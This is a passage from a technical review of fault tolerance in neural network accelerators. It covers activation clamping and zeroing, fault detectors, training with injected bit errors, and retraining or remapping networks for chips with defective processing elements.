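| Rule | 15 becomes | 50 becomes | 10^30 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaling | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Backflip | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Averaging | average of healthy maps | average of healthy maps | average of healthy maps |

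Geissler and colleagues tested the rules on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet with one or ten flips per image, all in the sign or exponent bits. With ten flips and no protection, at least 50% of images had a silent error when the faults were in weights, and at least 32% when they were in activations. Zeroing and Backflip did best overall, reducing the rate to about 1% or less for faults in weights and below 0.5% for faults in activations.

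Backflip's extra logic brought no clear benefit. Nearly all harmful weight faults flip the top exponent bit, and the resulting activations are usually so large that Backflip sets them to zero anyway. Averaging matched zeroing for faults in weights but did worse when many activations were faulty. Rescaling beat clamping for faults in weights but was the weakest of the five methods for faults in activations.

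Some errors are more dangerous than others, so Geissler and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 that sorts traffic-camera images into 11 classes. They counted an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. Faults in weights mostly produced the answer "car", which is often harmless because many of the mislabelled objects are other vehicles. Faults in activations most often produced "background", which is always critical.

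All the rules reduced critical errors about as much as they reduced errors in general. Zeroing and Backflip prevented over 99% of the cases in which a faulty weight made the network classify a pedestrian as a car, the most common critical error from weight faults. For faults in activations, they prevented over 91% of the most common critical errors.

### Why zeroing helped in some tests and did harm in another

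Chen and colleagues considered zeroing for Ranger but rejected it. When they set out-of-range values to zero in VGG16, the network got three of five inputs wrong. They argue that the change is too drastic and that multiplying by a zero in later operations can produce more zeros. Their finding seems to contradict the good results of Hoang and colleagues and Geissler and colleagues.

The conflict mostly disappears once faulty large values are considered separately from correct ones. Suppose a fault turns an activation whose correct value is v into a huge number, in a layer with bound T. Clamping leaves an error of T − v, and zeroing leaves an error of v. Zeroing therefore gives the smaller error whenever v is less than half of T, as it is for most activations in a typical layer. For example, if T = 10 and v = 2, the error is 8 after clamping and 2 after zeroing.

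Clamping, however, does less harm than zeroing when a correct activation exceeds the bound. If the bound is 10 and an unusual image produces an activation of 10.5, clamping changes it by 0.5, while zeroing removes the whole value, which is probably one of the strongest signals in the layer.

Chen and colleagues' test probably involved correct values of this kind, because they describe the result as a loss of the original model's accuracy. The five inputs may be the 5 of 50,000 unseen images that exceeded a bound in VGG16 without any fault, though Chen and colleagues don't say so. If they are, zeroing spoiled the output for 3 images in 50,000, which is much less alarming than three out of five.

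At that rate, zeroing at Ranger's bounds would cause more errors than it could prevent if harmful transient faults affect fewer than 60 images in a million. Zeroing is easier to justify for a flipped bit in weight memory, which can affect every image until the system reloads the weight. When a faulty weight corrupts a whole feature map, clamping can leave a strong false signal. Zeroing removes that signal, and a classifier can often classify correctly without one feature map.

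FT-ClipAct uses thresholds below the largest normal activation, so it must remove correct values more often than zeroing at Ranger's bounds would. Its tuning limits the damage, since a threshold that causes too many wrong answers in fault-free runs also lowers the AUC.

The exact replacement seems to matter less when the fault is in a single activation. Chen and colleagues also tried replacing out-of-range values with random numbers between zero and the bound. Across 1,000 injected faults, accuracy was the same as with clamping, although some wrong answers changed to other wrong labels. They preferred clamping because it always gives the same result for the same fault, which makes a safety-critical system easier to check.

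The evidence therefore favours zeroing for a classifier whose weight memory lacks ECC. Clamping is safer when ECC protects the weights, or when the network may receive inputs unlike those used for profiling, because more of the out-of-range values will then be correct.

### Detecting a fault and running the network again

A bound changes a suspicious value without checking whether the final answer is right. A detector instead raises an alarm, and the system can then repeat the computation to recover the exact answer. Repetition works for a transient fault in the arithmetic, which is unlikely to happen twice. If a bit flip has corrupted a stored weight, the system must first reload that weight from a clean copy. A permanent defect will corrupt the second run too unless the work moves to other hardware.

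There may also be too little time for a second run. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car has to process a camera frame every 33 milliseconds. An object detector that needs 25.5 milliseconds per frame can't run twice in that time.

Li, Hari and colleagues proposed an early detector in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications* (2017). It looks for sudden spikes in activations, which is nearly the same signal that Ranger uses. Chen and colleagues reimplemented the detector and report that it covered 99.5% of silent errors, with a computing overhead of about 74%. They also report a false-positive rate of over 30%, and each false alarm triggers an unnecessary second run.

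Ranger's bounds can also serve as a detector. They caught almost every silent error and raised few false alarms in the single-flip tests by Geissler and colleagues. For faults in weights, at least 99.7% of alarms came with a wrong answer, not counting runs that ended in infinity or NaN. For faults in activations, the share was 98% in ResNet-50, 91% in AlexNet and 82% in VGG-16. The remaining alarms came from faults that pushed a value out of range without changing the label. These false alarms do little harm because they only occur when there is a fault. Without faults, no activation left its range on any of the test images.

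NaN needs a separate check because testing whether it is above or below a bound always returns false, so range restriction alone would let it through. Geissler and colleagues treated infinity and NaN as detected errors and assumed the system would rerun the network or switch to a fallback. Such errors were rare with one fault, but with ten faulty weights they affected 22% of runs in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet, even with range restriction.

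#### Checking the weights when the answer is uncertain

*EPSILON* (Khalil and Hoque, 2025) uses low confidence as the first sign of a fault. It targets permanent faults in approximate accelerators, which save energy with multipliers that give slightly inexact results. It requires a multi-exit network, which has extra classifiers after some intermediate layers and can stop early if one of them is confident enough.

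If the top label at any exit has a probability above a set threshold, the network returns that label without further checks. Otherwise EPSILON compares the weights of each layer l with statistics recorded before deployment. It looks for a change in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights that exceeds

T_l = (3 + α_l) × σ_l

where σ_l is the standard deviation of the layer's fault-free weights and α_l, between 0 and 1, reflects the layer's importance. In a layer that exceeds this threshold, EPSILON finds every weight more than T_l away from the mean and replaces it with the nearest quartile of the layer's normal weights. Then it computes the answer again.

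Khalil and Hoque simulated stuck-at-1 faults in 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights in one layer at a time. On VGG16 with one type of approximate multiplier, their method averaged 80.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 over all layers and fault rates tested. They report averages of 76.19% for an earlier multi-exit method and 61.23% for an ordinary network, but the individual results they list average 72.9% and 62.6%, respectively.

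The EPSILON paper also gives 80.05% as the accuracy at a fault rate of 50%, but the average at that rate alone is 72.8%. Faults in the first convolutional layer were by far the hardest to repair. With half of that layer's weights faulty, accuracy was only 25.78%. On another network, WideResNet, EPSILON did worse than the ordinary network when this layer was faulty.

Khalil and Hoque give a theoretical limit on EPSILON's error rate, but they don't measure how many faults it detects or how often it raises a false alarm. They calculate the limit as 0.1855 for one set of conditions, but their formula gives about 0.62 for those numbers, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

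A more basic weakness of the design is that the check never triggers when a fault makes the network give a wrong output with high confidence. The repair also may not last, because if a memory cell is stuck at 1, writing a corrected weight into it can produce the same error again. A real chip would then need to store the correction elsewhere.

#### Checking the final scores

Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso (2026), in *ESupNNet*, look for signs of faults in the network's output. A trained classifier tends to give related labels similar scores. In their example, a network that classifies handwritten digits normally gives 6 its lowest score when it is shown a 7. After a bit flip, the network classified a 5 as a 7 but gave 6 one of its highest scores, which revealed the error.

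Their detector is a small second network that takes the main network's final scores and estimates whether a fault has made the answer wrong. They trained it on simulated bit flips in the main network's weights and biases; the main network itself stays unchanged. They rescale the scores to a fixed range before passing them to the detector, so that it can't rely on abnormally large values alone. In principle, it could therefore catch errors that Ranger misses because the values stay within the normal range.

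| Protected network | Wrong answers detected | False alarms among correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 95.40% | 2.57% | 0.993 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.31% | 3.79% | 0.983 |
| MNASNet | 94.18% | 7.61% | 0.982 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 93.72% | 7.15% | 0.981 |
| MobileNetV3 | 91.45% | 11.99% | 0.962 |

AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. The difference in false alarms may be due to the number of labels. EfficientNetV2-S and ResNet-50 have 1,000 labels and the other three have ten, and more scores give the detector more evidence.

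Cano-Páez and colleagues also tested many flips at once. With the detector, ResNet-50 had a reported accuracy of 99.6% at a bit error rate of 10^-6, although the network alone classifies only 80.86% of images correctly without any faults. The 99.6% must therefore count the detector's correct decisions, including wrong answers that it flagged, rather than correctly labelled images. The test left out results with infinity or NaN, which a simple filter can catch. For recovery, they suggest reloading the weights and running the network again, but they didn't test this.

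False alarms are a serious problem for this detector because faults are rare in normal use. In the tests, half of all answers were wrong because of a fault. If a harmful fault instead affected one image in a million, the detector would raise about 38,000 false alarms for every harmful fault, at the rate measured for ResNet-50. The true number could be lower, since half of the correct answers in the test came from runs with a harmless fault, which may trigger more alarms than fault-free runs. For comparison, based on Chen and colleagues' count, Ranger's bounds on VGG16 would raise about 100 false alarms in a million fault-free images.

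## How does training with injected faults make a network tolerant?

Fault-aware training changes a network's weights instead of restricting its activations. It can prepare a network for the known defects of one chip, but more often nobody knows in advance where the faults will be. Training then has to prepare the network for random faults by corrupting it repeatedly, in a different place each time.

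### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights w that minimise the average loss L(f(x; w), y). Here f(x; w) is the network's output for input x, y is the correct label, and L is a number that grows as the output gets worse. Fault-aware training takes the average over random faults as well as over training examples:

minimise over w: E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) ]

where w̃ is a corrupted copy of the weights and E is the expected value. If the faults affect activations, the corruption happens inside f instead. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because even a small network has far too many possible fault patterns, so each training step samples one pattern at random.

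Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, add the loss of the uncorrupted network, which stabilises training and protects fault-free accuracy:

minimise over w: E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

One step of their method, random bit error training, works like this:

1. Take a batch of training examples and limit every weight to the range from −w_max to w_max.
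2. Convert the weights to 8-bit integers, as the accelerator will store them.
3. Run the batch with these weights and compute the gradient, which gives the change in loss for a small change in each weight.
4. Flip each stored bit with probability p, run the same batch with the corrupted weights and compute a second gradient.
5. Add the two gradients, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the clean weights, which the training software keeps in floating point.

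Suppose a weight is 0.052 and the scale is 0.01, so the accelerator would store 5. Flipping bit 6 turns the 5 into 69, and the corrupted network runs with 0.69. If the gradient for this weight is −0.2 in the clean run and 0.6 in the corrupted run, and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.052 − 0.01 × (−0.2 + 0.6) = 0.048. The value 0.69 influences the update, but training then discards it. The next step flips other bits, so weight changes last only if they help against many fault patterns.

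A bit flip has no useful derivative, so step 5 treats it as if it had added a constant to the weight. *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar shortcut to accelerators that compute with analog signals. The method simulates the hardware's noise in the forward run but leaves it out of the gradient, so it can use noise models that are too complicated to differentiate. Training was up to 2.2 times as fast as standard noise-aware training, and peak memory use was up to 37.9% lower.

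### Bit errors caused by low voltage

Stutz and colleagues wanted to save energy by running an accelerator's on-chip memory below its safe voltage. Some memory cells then fail, and the number of failures rises exponentially as the voltage drops. Small manufacturing differences determine which cells fail, so every chip has its own pattern. If 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain two or more errors, which ordinary error-correcting codes (ECC) can't repair.

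Their main network, an image classifier, stores its 5.5 million weights in 8 bits each, or 44 million bits in total. At an error rate of 1%, each training step flips about 440,000 of them. This rate is 20,000 times the one at which AlexNet's accuracy fell to 51% in the experiments by Hoang and colleagues, although 8-bit storage limits the size of each error.

#### Storing the weights

The way the accelerator converts weights to integers greatly affects the network's tolerance to faults. Flipping the top bit shifts a weight by half the range that the integers cover. If the whole network shares one range, a single layer with large weights increases the possible error in every other layer. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 as Stutz and colleagues changed the scheme one feature at a time. Without faults, all five versions scored between 95.4% and 95.7%.

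| Storage scheme | 0.05% of bits flipped | 0.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 13.99% | 9.29% |
| A separate range for each layer | 94.49% | 75.24% |
| Ranges no longer symmetric around zero | 93.53% | 59.22% |
| Unsigned instead of signed integers | 93.03% | 83.00% |
| Rounding instead of cutting off decimals | 94.90% | 88.72% |

Stutz and colleagues attribute the drop in the third row to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is asymmetric. Without faults, training compensates for cut-off decimals, so the gain from rounding is easy to overlook. With 4-bit weights and only 0.05% of bits flipped, accuracy was 94.25% with rounding and 9.60% without it.

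#### Limiting the weights

Limiting weights to w_max in step 1 is called weight clipping. Unlike Ranger's clamp on activations, it applies only during training, so the finished network needs no extra comparisons.

Clipping the weights helps because it spreads the sum over more of them. A neuron with ten inputs, all equal to 1, can produce a sum of 1 with one weight of 1 and nine zeros, or with ten weights of 0.1. Either way it stores ten weights, so the average number of bit flips is the same. But the storage range has to fit the largest weight, so flipping a top bit shifts the sum by about 1 in the first case and only about 0.1 in the second. Shrinking all the weights equally would not help, because dividing every weight by ten divides both the errors and the sums by ten, which leaves the relative error unchanged.

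The training loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, so training favors higher confidence, which requires large differences between the final scores. If no single weight can be large, the network has to combine many moderate weights to produce those differences.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training the network to reach only 90% confidence instead of 100%. With w_max at 0.15 and 1% of bits flipped, this lowered accuracy from 86.92% to 70.60%, close to the 67.95% of a network without clipping. With w_max at 0.05, it made almost no difference, probably because even 90% confidence requires many weights at that limit. A limit of 0.025 was too strict and reduced fault-free accuracy from 95.68% to 92.90%.

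#### Accuracy and energy

Layers differ widely in the size of their weights, so one limit for the whole network may restrict only a few layers. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) therefore sets a separate limit for each layer. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without these per-layer limits. All rows use the improved storage scheme, and all but the last use 8-bit weights.

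| Training | No faults | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no injected errors | 95.68% | 88.72% | 67.95% | 31.35% |
| Clipping | 95.18% | 93.05% | 91.07% | 87.78% |
| Clipping and 1% bit errors | 95.10% | 93.64% | 92.59% | 91.35% |
| Clipping per layer | 95.04% | 93.79% | 92.96% | 91.86% |
| Clipping per layer and 1% bit errors | 95.38% | 94.38% | 93.64% | 92.98% |
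| The same with 4-bit weights | 95.17% | 94.05% | 93.35% | 92.52% |

Most of the improvement comes from clipping. At a bit error rate of 1%, clipping adds 23 percentage points of accuracy, and injecting errors adds only 1.5 more, or 0.7 with per-layer limits. Injection matters more at higher error rates and with fewer bits. For example, with 4-bit weights and a single limit, injection raises accuracy from 84.21% to 90.23% when 1.5% of bits flip.

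Injection and clipping also change the weights differently. Without clipping, random bit error training increased the number of large weights, and it left the network's confidence slightly less stable than clipping alone did. The even spread of weights therefore comes from clipping, not from the injected faults.

Injecting random faults prepares a network for chips it was not trained for, because no memory cell is faulty in every training step. By contrast, a network that Stutz and colleagues trained on one fixed fault pattern scored 92.6% on that pattern but 38.4% on random patterns with the same error rate.

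They also applied maps of failing cells from two real chips to the weights in software. On one chip, the failures were scattered much as in training, and the network with per-layer limits scored 92.42% with about 2.75% of bits wrong. On the other chip, the failures lined up in columns and mostly turned zeros into ones, which training hadn't simulated. The network still scored 92.66% with about 1.08% of bits wrong.

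If a network tolerates 1% bit errors, its memory can run at a voltage low enough to cut the energy of each access by roughly 30%. Stutz and colleagues report savings of about 20% with an accuracy loss of less than 0.8 percentage points for 8-bit weights, and about 30% with a loss of less than 2 points for 4-bit weights. These figures cover only the on-chip memory, so the percentage saving for the whole accelerator is smaller.

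### Permanent faults in the processing elements

A broken processing element can corrupt a whole set of activations, whereas a low-voltage error corrupts one stored weight. *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) studied an accelerator in which each processing element computes one or more feature maps, or channels, of a layer. A permanent fault can therefore leave an entire channel stuck at one value. The networks use one or two bits per weight and one to four per activation. With one-bit activations, a stuck channel contains only −1 or only 1.

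One method adds an error injection layer after activation functions or pooling steps. During training, this layer overwrites each channel with probability p, using one of the possible activation values. If p is 5% and the possible values are −1 and 1, a channel has a 2.5% chance of being overwritten with each value.

In the backward pass, the layer sets the gradient of every overwritten activation to zero. The new value doesn't depend on the original, so a small change in the original couldn't have affected the loss. Stutz and colleagues don't do this for flipped weights, because a weight with one flipped bit still depends on its original value.

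To measure tolerance, Zahid and colleagues fixed one channel at a time at each possible value, tried every channel, and recorded the lowest accuracy. The results for the one-bit network on CIFAR-10 are:

| Training | No faults | Worst single stuck channel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.57% | 50.83% |
| Faults in all layers at once, 5% | 82.57% | 81.32% |
| Faults in one layer per epoch, 5% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
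| Faults in one layer per epoch, 10% | 84.75% | 82.43% |
| Faults in one layer per epoch, 15% | 84.25% | 82.09% |

Corrupting one layer per epoch (one pass through the training data) protected the network about as well as corrupting them all, and it avoided the loss of fault-free accuracy. It took no more epochs than ordinary training. On ImageNet, a larger network's worst-case accuracy rose from 22.80% to 49.92%, while its fault-free accuracy stayed at about 54.2%.

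This tolerance can replace a lot of spare hardware. Zahid and colleagues calculated that keeping the worst-case error at 13.84% in a network with two-bit weights and activations would require triplicating 278 channels after ordinary training, but only 2 after fault-aware training.

### Whether the injected faults must match the real ones

Zahid and colleagues compared their method with Dropout2D, a form of dropout that switches off whole channels instead of single neurons. Dropout2D did slightly better on stuck channels in four of five networks, partly because of the injection rates used in the comparison. When their method used the best injection rates they report for it, Dropout2D led in three networks, by less than half a percentage point.

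Dropout2D only inserts zeros, so it is surprising that the networks also tolerated channels stuck at values as high as 15. A likely explanation is that a network becomes tolerant by learning not to depend on any single channel, and the particular wrong value matters less.

Dropout2D removes whole channels during training, and it did worse when the fault had a different shape. A fault in the link between two layers can corrupt the same pixel in every channel. Training with this kind of fault gave worst-case accuracies 2.5 to 4.3 points higher than training with Dropout2D.

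Ma and Bloom found a smaller effect in their 8-bit networks that predict a number. They expected particle strikes to flip runs of neighbouring bits in the stored weights, but in training they used a cruder substitute, setting blocks of neighbouring weights to zero or reversing their signs. Simulating the bit flips exactly instead changed the extra prediction error by only 3.3%. Both versions also used a special training penalty and a repair step at run time, so the result may not hold for fault-aware training alone. Still, it is consistent with the dropout comparison. Training should corrupt the same groups of numbers as the real fault, but the exact wrong values seem to matter less.

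### Why faults in 32-bit values made training unstable

In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025) trained networks to withstand several transient bit flips during one inference run. They used a small network for handwritten digits from MNIST and a larger one, MobileNetV2, for CIFAR-10. If a 1% loss of accuracy is acceptable, the MNIST network can withstand over 50% more flips than after ordinary training, and MobileNetV2 can withstand three times as many.

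The test conditions were favourable because Vinck and colleagues tested each network with the same number of flips used in its training, whereas a deployed network has to handle whatever number occurs. They also report that fault-free accuracy was identical after both kinds of training. But the networks tested without faults had also been trained without them, so the comparison doesn't show whether training with injected faults reduces fault-free accuracy.

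Their simulated accelerator stores weights and activations as 8-bit integers but uses 32 bits for biases and accumulators. It converts a value x to b bits and back with a scale s:

x̂ = s × clamp(round(x / s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

During training, the software adjusts s to the range of the values it stores. Flips in 32-bit numbers can produce enormous values, which disrupt this adjustment. For example, if a layer's activations normally reach 6, s is 6/127, or about 0.047. A fault that pushed the estimated range to 6 million would raise s to about 47,000, and every ordinary activation would round to zero.

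Vinck and colleagues therefore stopped injecting faults into the 32-bit parts and assumed that the hardware protects them. This is a serious restriction because Jonckers and colleagues found that the 32-bit accumulators are very vulnerable. It means the gains of 50% and 200% apply to the less dangerous faults. Random bit error training avoids the instability by corrupting only weights of 8 bits or fewer, where the storage range limits the error.

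### How many faults to inject

Training with a higher fault rate than the one expected in use can work better than training with the expected rate. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, studied analog accelerators, in which every weight is slightly wrong instead of a few being very wrong. They added random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-100 image classifier, with a standard deviation set as a fraction of the largest weight in each filter.

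When the network ran with 7% noise, its accuracy was 47.09% after ordinary training, 59.39% after training with 7% noise and 61.36% after training with 8% noise. The difference between the last two figures is smaller than the variation between noise samples. But training with more noise than expected in use gave the best result at all four noise levels tested, although the margin was negligible at the lowest level.

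The extra noise seems to work by reducing overfitting. On the training images of another dataset, a network generally did best at the noise level it had trained with. On new images, the network trained with the most noise did best at every noise level.

Injecting too many faults during training reduces fault-free accuracy, especially on harder tasks. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, Stutz and colleagues measured a fault-free accuracy of 63.23% without clipping or injected errors, 62.58% with clipping, and 57.70% with clipping and 1% bit errors during training. Injecting faults in more places also reduces fault-free accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 95.38% with errors only in the weights to 90.84% with errors in the weights, inputs and activations, but accuracy with 0.5% of activation bits flipped rose from 80.17% to 86.49%.

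The benefit also depends on the type of network. *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors with Logic Neural Networks* (2026) compares two networks that score about 80% without faults, one built from logic gates and the other a conventional quantised network. With about 10% of the input bits flipped, fault-aware training raised the logic network's score from about 47% to 72%, but the conventional network's only from 36% to 46%.

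Faults can also prevent a network from learning at all if they start too early. Stutz and colleagues wait until the fault-free loss on CIFAR-10 falls below 1.75 before injecting faults; random guessing among the ten labels gives a loss of about 2.3. Jacobson and colleagues found that strong noise can make the gradients so small that training stalls, and that increasing the noise gradually helps.

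Training with injected faults may require more data, even when it succeeds. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained thousands of language models while randomly dropping small blocks of weights from their calculations. The higher the fault rate, the more text a model needed to get the same benefit from its training data as a fault-free model.

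## How is a network retrained for one defective chip?

A permanent defect stays in one place, so an engineer can find it by testing the chip and then adapt the network to that chip. McCourt and colleagues consider this easier than training for random faults and compare it to a brain adapting to a small local injury. But the adapted network suits only that chip. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit errors, it lost more than half its accuracy on other patterns.

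Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) worked out the basic method in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*. They used a simulated accelerator modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit, with a grid of 256 × 256 processing elements.

### Which weights a defective element disables

A layer usually has more weights than the array has processing elements. The software therefore cuts the layer's weight matrix into tiles the size of the array and loads them one after another. In the accelerator that Zhang and colleagues studied, the weight from input p to neuron q always goes to

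row = p mod N, column = q mod N

where N is the number of rows and columns in the array, "mod" gives the remainder after division, and all counting starts from zero.

Suppose a layer has eight inputs and eight neurons, so its weight matrix is 8 × 8, and the array is 4 × 4. The array then processes the layer in four tiles. If the element in row 1, column 2 is defective, it affects one weight in each tile:

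| Inputs in the tile | Neurons in the tile | Weight on the defective element |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | from input 1 to neuron 2 |
| 4 to 7 | 0 to 3 | from input 5 to neuron 2 |
| 0 to 3 | 4 to 7 | from input 1 to neuron 6 |
| 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | from input 5 to neuron 6 |

Neurons 2 and 6 each lose two of their eight weights, and the other six neurons lose none. In a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons on the 256 × 256 array, each element processes between 49 and 64 of the four million weights.

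In convolutional layers, the row depends on the input channel and the column on the output channel, so all the weights that connect the same two channels are mapped to the same element. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, which has 5 × 5 filters, one defective element disables all 25 weights between one input channel and one output channel.

### Finding the defective elements

Zhang and colleagues assume that standard factory tests provide the fault map. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) proposes a much faster test that an accelerator could also run after deployment. The test loads known weights, feeds in known inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones.

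A wrong output shows which column is faulty, but the row is harder to find because each column adds up the products from all its rows. Suppose every test input is 1 and one weight register holds a value that is too large by 4. The column's output is then too large by 4, whichever row the register is in.

FLARE gives each row a different input, using numbers that share no common factors, such as 3, 5, 7 and 11. If the error of 4 is in the row with input 7, the output is off by 28. Of the four inputs, only 7 divides 28, so the test identifies both the row and the size of the error. An error of 15 in the same row shifts the output by 105, which is divisible by 3, 5 and 7, so a second pass with other inputs is needed to identify the row. With every input set to 1, for example, the output is off by 15, and 105 / 15 = 7, which is the faulty row's input in the first pass.

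A single stuck bit changes a weight by a power of two, which has no odd factors above 1, so one pass with odd inputs is enough to find the faulty row. For other errors, one pass finds the row with a probability above 98% on arrays of up to 256 × 256 that use 16-bit integers. Each pass adds at most two clock cycles. With 8-bit integers, one pass can't cover such a large array, because there are at most 32 numbers up to 127 no two of which share a factor above 1.

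FLARE only finds faults in weight registers, and it assumes at most one per column. This is reasonable for a chip with few defects. If four faults are scattered at random over 256 columns, the chance that two share a column is about 2%. But if a quarter of the elements are defective, each column has about 64 of them, and the chip needs a different test.

### Removing the affected weights and retraining the rest

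Zhang and colleagues' simpler method, fault-aware pruning, removes every weight that the array would load into a defective element. The chip also needs a bypass circuit that sends the partial sum from the row above around that element. Loading a zero weight isn't enough, because the sum would still pass through the element's adder. For example, if the incoming sum is 5 and bit 20 of the adder's output is stuck at 1, the element passes on 1,048,581 even though its own product is zero.

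The full method also retrains the weights that remain:

1. Test the chip and record its defective elements in a fault map.
2. Use the mapping to find every weight that belongs on a defective element, and set it to zero.
3. Train the network for one epoch in the usual way.
4. Set the weights from step 2 to zero again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a chosen number of epochs, then load the network onto the chip with the bypasses switched on.

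Step 4 is necessary because training usually changes the removed weights too. Without it, the other weights would adapt to connections that don't exist on the chip.

Retraining helps because the inputs to a neuron often carry overlapping information. Suppose a neuron computes 0.6a + 0.4b, and a and b are nearly equal for most images. If the chip loses the second weight, the sum falls by about 40%. Retraining can restore the sum by raising the first weight to about 1. This solution is unreliable when training with random faults, because the fault might remove the first weight instead.

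### Accuracy with defective elements

To simulate realistic defects, Zhang and colleagues converted their design into logic gates and fixed randomly chosen points in the circuit at 0 or 1. They left out the memories, which ECC can protect, and the control logic, which takes up little of the chip. They repeated each experiment ten times with faults in different places.

Without protection, four defective elements cut a speech-recognition network's accuracy on the TIMIT dataset from 74.13% to 39.69%. Those four elements process only about 240 of the four million weights in each of the network's two middle layers. The stuck bits often had high place values, so the faulty outputs were far larger than the correct ones.

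Removing the weights did much less harm than computing with them incorrectly. For the TIMIT network and a network that reads MNIST digits, pruning alone caused a negligible loss of accuracy with up to 25% of the elements defective. At 50%, pruning alone was no longer enough, but retraining kept both networks close to their original accuracy.

AlexNet, which Zhang and colleagues trained to recognise objects in the PASCAL VOC2007 photo collection, was more sensitive to defects. Its accuracy fell markedly with pruning alone, and with half the elements defective it still lost 8% after retraining. They attribute this sensitivity partly to the mapping for convolutional layers, where one defect removes a whole channel of a filter. They suggest that a better mapping might reduce the loss but didn't test one.

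A simpler alternative is to switch off every column that contains a defect and run the unchanged network on the rest. That preserves the exact answer but soon makes the accelerator too slow. If 1% of the elements fail at random, about 92% of the columns contain at least one defect.

These results depend on the defects being scattered. In the 4 × 4 example, four defects in different columns would leave every neuron with six of its eight weights. Four defects in column 2 would remove every weight of neurons 2 and 6, leaving those neurons with no weights to retrain. One of the two real memory chips that Stutz and colleagues examined had failures lined up in columns, so tests with uniformly random faults may be too optimistic for some chips.

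Zhang and colleagues also left defects caused by ageing for later work. This gap matters because, as Zheng and colleagues found at ByteDance, many GPU defects appear only after months of use. Each new defect changes the fault map, so the network may need retraining again. Each round took up to an hour for AlexNet, and methods such as *Reduce* (2023) and *eFAT* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) try to reduce the total retraining needed for many chips.

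### Putting unimportant weights on defective elements

Retraining may be impractical if a manufacturer has many defective chips, and it is impossible if the user doesn't have the training data. In *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI*, Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues give these reasons for SalvageDNN, a 2020 method that avoids retraining. SalvageDNN still removes the weights on defective elements, but first rearranges the network so that those weights are as unimportant as possible.

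Hanif and Shafique, in *Robust and Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Systems*, illustrate the rearrangement with four small filters. Each filter fills one column of a 4 × 4 array:

| Array row | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.63 | 0.25 | 0.59 | −0.71 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.41 | −0.39 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.43 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.67 | −0.66 |

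Suppose the defective elements are in row 0 of column 0, row 3 of column 1 and row 2 of column 2. With the filters in their normal order, the network loses the weights −0.63, 0.37 and 0.45, whose absolute values add up to 1.45. If the columns hold filters 2, 1, 4 and 3 instead, it loses 0.25, 0.17 and 0.34, which add up to 0.76. No other order of the four filters gives a lower total.

SalvageDNN minimises the total saliency of the lost weights. Saliency is an estimate of how much each weight matters to the network, and the example uses each weight's size as a simple substitute. Reordering the filters also reorders their outputs, so the software rearranges the next layer's weights to match. It does this before deployment, which avoids extra memory operations while the network runs. For VGG11, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, finding the new arrangement takes about two minutes on an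 ordinary processor.

The method controls which weights are lost, but not how many. Hanif and Shafique note in *eFAT* that this kind of mapping still reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends partly on how many elements are defective. The method should therefore work best on chips with few defects. If half the array is defective, every arrangement removes about half the weights in each filter, and some of those are bound to be important.

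Rearranging weights can be harder on chips that compute inside arrays of resistive memory cells, because moving whole rows or columns disrupts the regular flow of data. *Row-Column Hybrid Grouping for Fault-Resilient Multi-Bit Weight Representation on IMC Arrays* (2025) instead compensates for stuck cells by changing how the cells represent a single weight. Each weight is the difference between a positive and a negative group of cells, so a weight of 19 can be 19 − 0. If a stuck cell forces the negative group to read 4, storing 23 in the positive group still gives 19. This restores the exact weight without retraining, as long as the healthy cells have enough range left to make up the difference.

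### Using defective elements instead of bypassing them

Pruning discards a defective element completely, even if only one of its bits is stuck. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2025) describes ways to keep using such an element. They work because a bit stuck at the correct value is harmless.

One technique scales or shifts the numbers so that the affected bit already has the value it is stuck at. Suppose the link that carries activations into an element has its top exponent bit stuck at 0, which is harmless for BF16 numbers smaller than 2. If the layer's activations reach 12, dividing them all by 8 brings the largest down to 1.5, and the fault has no effect. The accelerator then multiplies the finished sum by 8 to recover the correct result.

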